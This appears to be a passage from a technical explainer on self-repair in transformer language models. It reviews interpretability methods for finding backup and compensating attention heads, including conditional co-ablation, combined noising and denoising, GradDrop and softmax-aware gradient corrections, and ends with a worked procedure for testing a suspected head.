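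The choice of task may also make self-repair look more consistent than it is. In every prompt, the model has to give the same kind of verdict in the same place, and the researchers selected components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". The same few neurons can therefore do the repair each time. On ordinary text, the answer could be any word, and the neurons that do the repair change from prompt to prompt.

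Even γ, the measured strength of a counterweight, depends on whether the other counterweights are free to respond. This is the same interaction problem that affects ordinary ablations. Head 11.10 failed the test on IOI because its response was curved. When Ahmad and colleagues also held head 10.7 at its value from the partner prompt, the response became linear and γ nearly quadrupled. Head 10.7 had been absorbing most of the signal that 11.10 would otherwise have responded to.

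### Why training might produce it

Nobody ablates heads during ordinary training, so it isn't obvious why a model should learn to cope with it.

Self-repair can arise without dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so discourages the model from depending on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found the hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout or the related techniques that skip whole layers. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout. Dropout may still increase the amount of self-repair, and comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with dropout and one without, could measure this.

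A related conjecture is that components fail often enough in normal use to have the same effect. A name mover might miss the right name in an awkwardly worded sentence, and a later head that supplied it would then improve the prediction. Training would reward that head even without any ablation. If this is right, we would expect the backups to respond gradually, as they do, but other origins are equally compatible with that response, so it's weak evidence.

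Self-repair could also be a by-product. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but the normalisation result made them doubt it. Dividing by the stream's size is part of the architecture, and the repair results from how an ablation changes that size. Copy suppression lowers the model's prediction error on ordinary text, and training could favour it for that reason alone, though McDougall and colleagues say they don't know why models form heads that do this. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in their four models before instruction tuning, so whatever produces them acts during the original training on text.

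The broadest proposal is iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a provisional answer and each layer's update tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads may be able to perform the same task, and the first to do so leaves a signal that the task is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing and a later head performs the task instead.

Rushing and Nanda tested some of what this predicts. They tripled the output of a head in GPT-2 medium and added it to the stream that the head reads. The head then contributed less to the correct token, and larger additions reduced its contribution further. They also gave the IOI backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to move names. On more general text, the backups sometimes do so without any intervention.

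Other evidence counts against iterative inference as a general account. Adding some heads' output back to their input made them contribute more, not less. Rushing and Nanda also report, from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. The S-inhibition heads depend on a specific chain of earlier heads that the model could not easily repeat in each layer. In the simplest version of the hypothesis, a later head reads the current draft of the answer directly. That fits poorly with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the direction that predicts the name had little effect on the backup heads' repair. The "job done" signal would have to be something else, and Rushing and Nanda present the whole hypothesis as speculative. Their experiments show how trained heads respond to a changed stream. Testing whether training rewards iterative refinement would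 require following these heads as they form.

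## Finding components that compensation hides

Ablating each head in an intact model won't reveal a dormant backup, because the backup isn't contributing anything yet. Some methods therefore put the model in a different state before measuring, while others try to correct measurements from the intact model.

### Ablating in two stages

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from a primary set, the heads that a researcher already believes do the job. For every other head, the researcher takes three steps:

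1. Ablate the head in the intact model and record how the logits change.
2. Ablate the primary set, then ablate the head as well, and record the further change.
3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

The heads whose effect grows most are the most likely backups. The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model. Raising every logit equally therefore counts as no change, and the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer.

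With the three name movers as the primary set, GPT-2 small has 141 candidates and the method takes 284 runs per prompt. On one GPU with 48 prompts, scoring took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

The paper proves that the first step alone can be uninformative. Suppose the model's output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 with the primary set intact and 0 without it, and b is the output of a backup head, normally 1. Another head, n, also outputs 1, but the model's output doesn't depend on it. In the intact model, ablating either head leaves the model's output at 1, and the slope of that output with respect to either head is 0 (for b, the slope is 1 − q). The two heads have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score calculated from those quantities ranks them equally. Without the primary set, the model's output equals b, so ablating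 b lowers it from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

In the Möbius expansion, the growth in a head's effect is exactly the sum of its interactions, of every order, with the primary set. The damage from ablating the primary set and the head together, minus the damage from ablating the primary set alone, contains only the terms that include the head. Subtracting the head's single effect then leaves the interactions. With three name movers there are seven of these (three pairwise, three three-way and one four-way), and the method measures only their sum. Measuring just the three pairwise terms for each candidate would take twice as many runs.

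The ranking isn't exactly this sum, because it compares sizes and ignores signs. A head that goes from harmful to equally helpful gets a growth of zero, even though its interaction with the primary set is large. Backup head 11.2 changed sign in roughly this way when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers.

### How well it recovers the IOI backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* scores each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

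| Heads ranked by | AUC for the eight documented backups |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect without the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth, pairwise interactions only | 0.927 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |
| Growth, with the wrong primary set | 0.40 |

The last row tests whether any ablation that does enough damage would expose the backups. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, overall change to the output and depth in the network. Ablating those sets exposed the backups slightly worse than guessing, so the result depends on which heads are ablated.

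Despite the high AUC, only four of the top eight heads are documented backups, and only six of the top 20. The comparison also favours the method, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight documented backups by their direct effects after ablating the name movers. The paper therefore also tests a second list of five dormant heads, chosen using only the intact model's attention patterns, output weights and direct contributions. Growth identifies these even more reliably, with an AUC of 0.983.

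The proof covers only scores based on a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect, and the intact model contains other information about the backups. Co-activation ranks heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers from prompt to prompt. It needs no ablation and reaches an AUC of 0.93.

### Do the recovered heads carry the repair?

The researchers tested whether the selected heads contribute to self-repair by ablating the name movers and freezing the top eight heads at their intact outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads.

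However, two rival rankings look better by this test. Freezing the top eight heads by co-activation lowered performance by 1.97. Freezing the top eight by the best gradient score computed on the intact model lowered it by 1.36, although none of those heads is a documented backup.

Erasers may explain part of this. An eraser loses most of its effect once there is nothing to erase, so its growth is negative and it falls to the bottom of the ranking. But freezing an eraser at its intact output keeps it erasing, which lowers the logit difference. Freezing therefore captures both kinds of repair, while growth detects only backups. Freezing the eight heads whose direct contributions rose most, which often include negative name mover 10.7, lowered the logit difference by 1.62.

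The same mismatch could have weakened the paper's broader test. The researchers used three prompt templates with each of four primary sets (name movers, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads), for 12 cases in total. In each case, they compared growth with the loss from freezing each head. The rank correlation was positive in 11 cases but averaged only 0.123. It was highest for name movers (0.204) and almost zero for duplicate-token heads (0.030). Growth would usually predict which heads carry the repair better than chance, but not by much.

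The paper also measures incompleteness by ablating the name movers in the full model and in a model where only the circuit's heads are active, then comparing the two drops in logit difference. The drops differed by 0.47 for the circuit without backups. Adding the eight heads whose effects grew most reduced this gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. Ranking heads by the size of their effect without the name movers, rather than by growth, reduced it to 0.18.

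According to the paper, the simpler ranking gets the size of the response right but picks the wrong heads. When the researchers ablated the name movers along with the top eight heads from each ranking, the average gap between the logit difference and its value without the documented backups was 0.99 for the growth ranking and 1.71 for the simpler one. This favours the growth ranking, but the gap for random heads was only 1.24.

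Results in other models are mixed too. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, the four strongest induction heads were used as the primary set and ablated along with ten more heads. Heads chosen by growth did more damage than random heads in all eight models. In three of them, however, heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did even more damage.

The method's main practical limit is that someone has to supply the primary set. An incomplete set can work, since one name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.74. Compensation can also hide the primary heads themselves. On IOI, denoising would have supplied the right set, because it ranks the three name movers highest.

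### Combining noising and denoising

Circuit discovery methods don't need a primary set, but most rely on noising alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* works out which inputs to an AND, OR or ADDER gate each kind of search would find. The paper looks for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another.

| Search | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, with greedy search or learned masks | All inputs | One input | All inputs |
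| Noising, with gradient estimates | All inputs | None | All inputs |
| Denoising, with greedy search or learned masks | One input | All inputs | All inputs |
| Denoising, with gradient estimates | None | All inputs | All inputs |

A greedy search such as ACDC finds one of the two inputs to an OR because its deletions are permanent. Corrupting the first input changes nothing, so the search deletes it. Corrupting the second then breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps it. Which input it keeps depends only on the search order. A gradient estimate finds neither input because it assesses each one with the other intact.

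The pressure to keep circuits small makes this worse, because a circuit without the redundant inputs can be just as faithful.

To fix this, the researchers run both tests. Their modified ACDC deletes an edge only if the changes from noising and denoising it add up to less than a threshold. For EAP, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, they add the two estimates. For EdgePruning, which learns a mask over edges, they train one mask for each direction and average them. Each modified method takes roughly twice as much computation as the original.

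Keeping the two results separate also identifies the type of gate. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER. This classification depends on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges will appear only there and look like AND edges. The method therefore keeps the two circuits about the same size. But if they were exactly the same size, the number of edges found only by noising would equal the number found only by denoising, so the method would identify as many AND edges as OR edges regardless of what the model contains.

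The researchers tested the combined search in GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found by both tests damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. The combined search was also more consistent. Across 30 random seeds on IOI, with 1,000-edge circuits, the average number of edges that differed between two runs fell by 22 for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for EdgePruning.

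The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the noising circuits did, except with EAP, where the combined circuits were clearly better. The paper therefore acknowledges that its contribution is mainly theoretical. We would also expect this result if the added edges are backups, which matter only when something else fails.

### Cancellation in gradient estimates

Separate runs for every component become impractical in large models. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. Attribution patching estimates all of their effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

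estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the outcome at the clean activation

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that self-repair can make this estimate far too small. Suppose corrupting a component has a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of +0.9, because later layers compensate. The true total is −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is −1 + 0.99 = −0.01, which is ten times too small because the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

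To find components that compensation hides, GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. This has the same effect as holding the layer at its clean value, so the layer can't compensate. GradDrop then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and a single later layer does all the compensating. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. The total is 1.1, and dividing by 11 gives 0.1. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible. In a deeper model the increase would be smaller, because the one informative estimate is averaged with more uninformative ones.

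Kramár and colleagues tested whether cancellation was the cause by examining the three most important neurons that GradDrop recovered in Pythia-12B. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause, perhaps indirect paths that cancel each other. GradDrop also helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because near-perfect cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts.

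GradDrop estimates the effect of noising one component, and that effect is small when compensation works. Even a perfect estimate would therefore rank a well-compensated component low. This is why GradDrop, the best intact-model gradient score in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, was so poor at identifying the IOI backups. Subtracting its score on the intact model from its score after the name movers were removed gave an AUC of 0.938. Nearly all the improvement came from comparing two states of the model.

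Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the remaining components to check for any that the estimates miss. The results put an upper limit on the largest effect still hidden among them. The check relies on effects within a subset roughly adding up, which is least safe to assume when the missed components can substitute for one another.

### Softmax redistribution

Compensation can also happen inside a single attention head. A head outputs a weighted average of values, which carry information from earlier positions. To set the weights, it gives each position a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Lowering one score therefore raises the weights of all the other positions.

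*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with three positions whose attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0, which gives an output of 1. Removing either of the first two scores moves all the weight to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position and lowers the output to 0. An earlier component that raises one of these scores will therefore look unimportant, just as one input to an OR gate does when both are on.

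The gradient vanishes for the same reason. If s is a position's weight and g is how much the outcome changes per unit of that weight, then

gradient for score j = sⱼ × the sum over other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Positions with similar information have similar values of g, so their differences are close to zero. Positions with different information have tiny weights, so they add almost nothing either.

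Edin and colleagues respond by flattening the weights during the backward pass only. They recompute the softmax at a temperature of 2, which halves every score. If the weights in the example were 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, they would become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The larger third weight roughly triples the gradient for the first score. Flattening is meant to approximate the effect of perturbing several scores at once. Kramár and colleagues also correct the softmax step, by recomputing the weights after each patch, but their correction better estimates the effect of changing one query or key alone. For the head in this example, the true effect of such a change is still close to zero.

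The full method, GIM, makes two more changes to the backward pass. It holds the normalisation factor fixed, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if X = 3 and the model multiplies 4X by 5X, the result is 180. Setting X to zero would reduce the result by 180, but the ordinary gradient estimate of that reduction is 360, because it counts the effect of X once through each factor.

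In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, GIM averaged 2.13 on a benchmark measure of how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers, compared with 1.56 for the next-best method tested on every task. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful components can outperform the full model. On a second measure, which scores how closely a circuit matches the full model, GIM was only about as good as existing methods. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful components from harmful ones. This is different from being better at finding hidden components.

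The softmax correction also seems to contribute least of the three changes. The researchers removed the changes one at a time on a related task, which was to identify the input words that matter to an answer. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a fact-checking dataset, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.34 without the fixed normalisation, to 0.49 without the halving, and only to 0.60 without the softmax correction.

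Edin and colleagues found redistribution in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 instances per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts also depend on thresholds that they chose for convenience. Their correction assumes that a perturbation always affects all the interchangeable scores. When it affects only one, the ordinary gradient is right and the corrected one overestimates the effect.

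### When redundancy reverses a ranking

Gradients can also rank redundant components too high. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradient scores with ablation effects in transformers on two tasks. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing a sequence but 0.27 for sorting one, and was as low as −0.18 for individual random seeds. Gradient scores were too high for components in early layers and too low for components in late ones. Ablating the underrated late components cut accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input by 36.4% ± 22.8%.

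Ye describes the overvalued early components as having negligible functional impact, but ablating them together did 14 times the damage predicted from ablating them separately. Unless that joint damage was tiny, the components are better described as redundant, since each is dispensable only while the others remain. The gradient ranking would then overstate the effect of losing one component but be closer to the effect of losing the group. The study covers only two algorithmic tasks and at most ten seeds, so it can't show how often this happens in language models.

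### Testing one suspected head

Suppose ablating a late head barely lowers the logit difference on IOI, but a researcher suspects that the head matters. The researcher can narrow down the possibilities by measuring how much the head's direct contribution to the logits changes between the corrupted and clean prompts, along with the effects of noising and denoising the head.

| Own term | Noising | Denoising | Likely explanation |
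|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Large | The head contributes without much compensation |
| Large | Small | Large | Other components can replace it on the clean prompt, as with name mover 9.9 |
| Large | Small | Small | Later components erase most of what it writes on either prompt |
| Near zero | Large | Near zero | It supplies information that other clean components need, as with induction head 5.5 |
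| Near zero | Large | Large | It acts through later components and can restore the behaviour alone |
| Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | It is irrelevant, it is a dormant backup, or its output is the same on both prompts |

In the second and third rows, something is compensating. Suppose the head's own term contributes 0.8 but ablating the head has an effect of only 0.3. The researcher should first repeat the ablation with the final normalisation fixed. If the effect rises to 0.8, normalisation did all the repair and there is no later component to find.

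If the loss stays at 0.3, there are two ways to list candidate components. One is to look for later components whose own terms rose when the head was ablated, which finds backups and erasers. The other is to run conditional co-ablation with the head as the primary set, which finds backups and components whose output stays the same but matters more. Three tests then distinguish these types of component. The figures here are invented losses in logit difference, with normalisation fixed in the first three columns.

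| Test on the later component | Backup | Eraser | Independent contributor | Same output, used differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate it alone | 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ablate the suspected head, then this one as well | 0.5 more | No more | 0.4 more | 0.4 more |
| Ablate the suspected head and freeze this one at its intact output | 0.5 more | 0.5 more | No more | No more |

Identifying a backup takes both tests, because the freezing test can't distinguish it from an eraser and the second test can't distinguish it from an independent contributor. IOI heads 9.0 and 9.7 can only fit the last column, because ablating the name movers can't change their outputs. If freezing each candidate separately recovers almost none of the missing 0.5, the repair is probably spread across many components, and the researcher needs to freeze them in groups.

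A head in the last row of the first table needs a different approach, because it may itself be the backup. The researcher should ablate the heads it might replace and measure its effect again. If those heads are unknown, it is reasonable to start with the ones that rank highest under denoising. If the effect does not grow, this rules out only that the head backs up that particular set.

Before dismissing the head, the researcher should also repeat the first three measurements with a different kind of corrupted prompt. With swapped names, the induction heads would also be in the last row.
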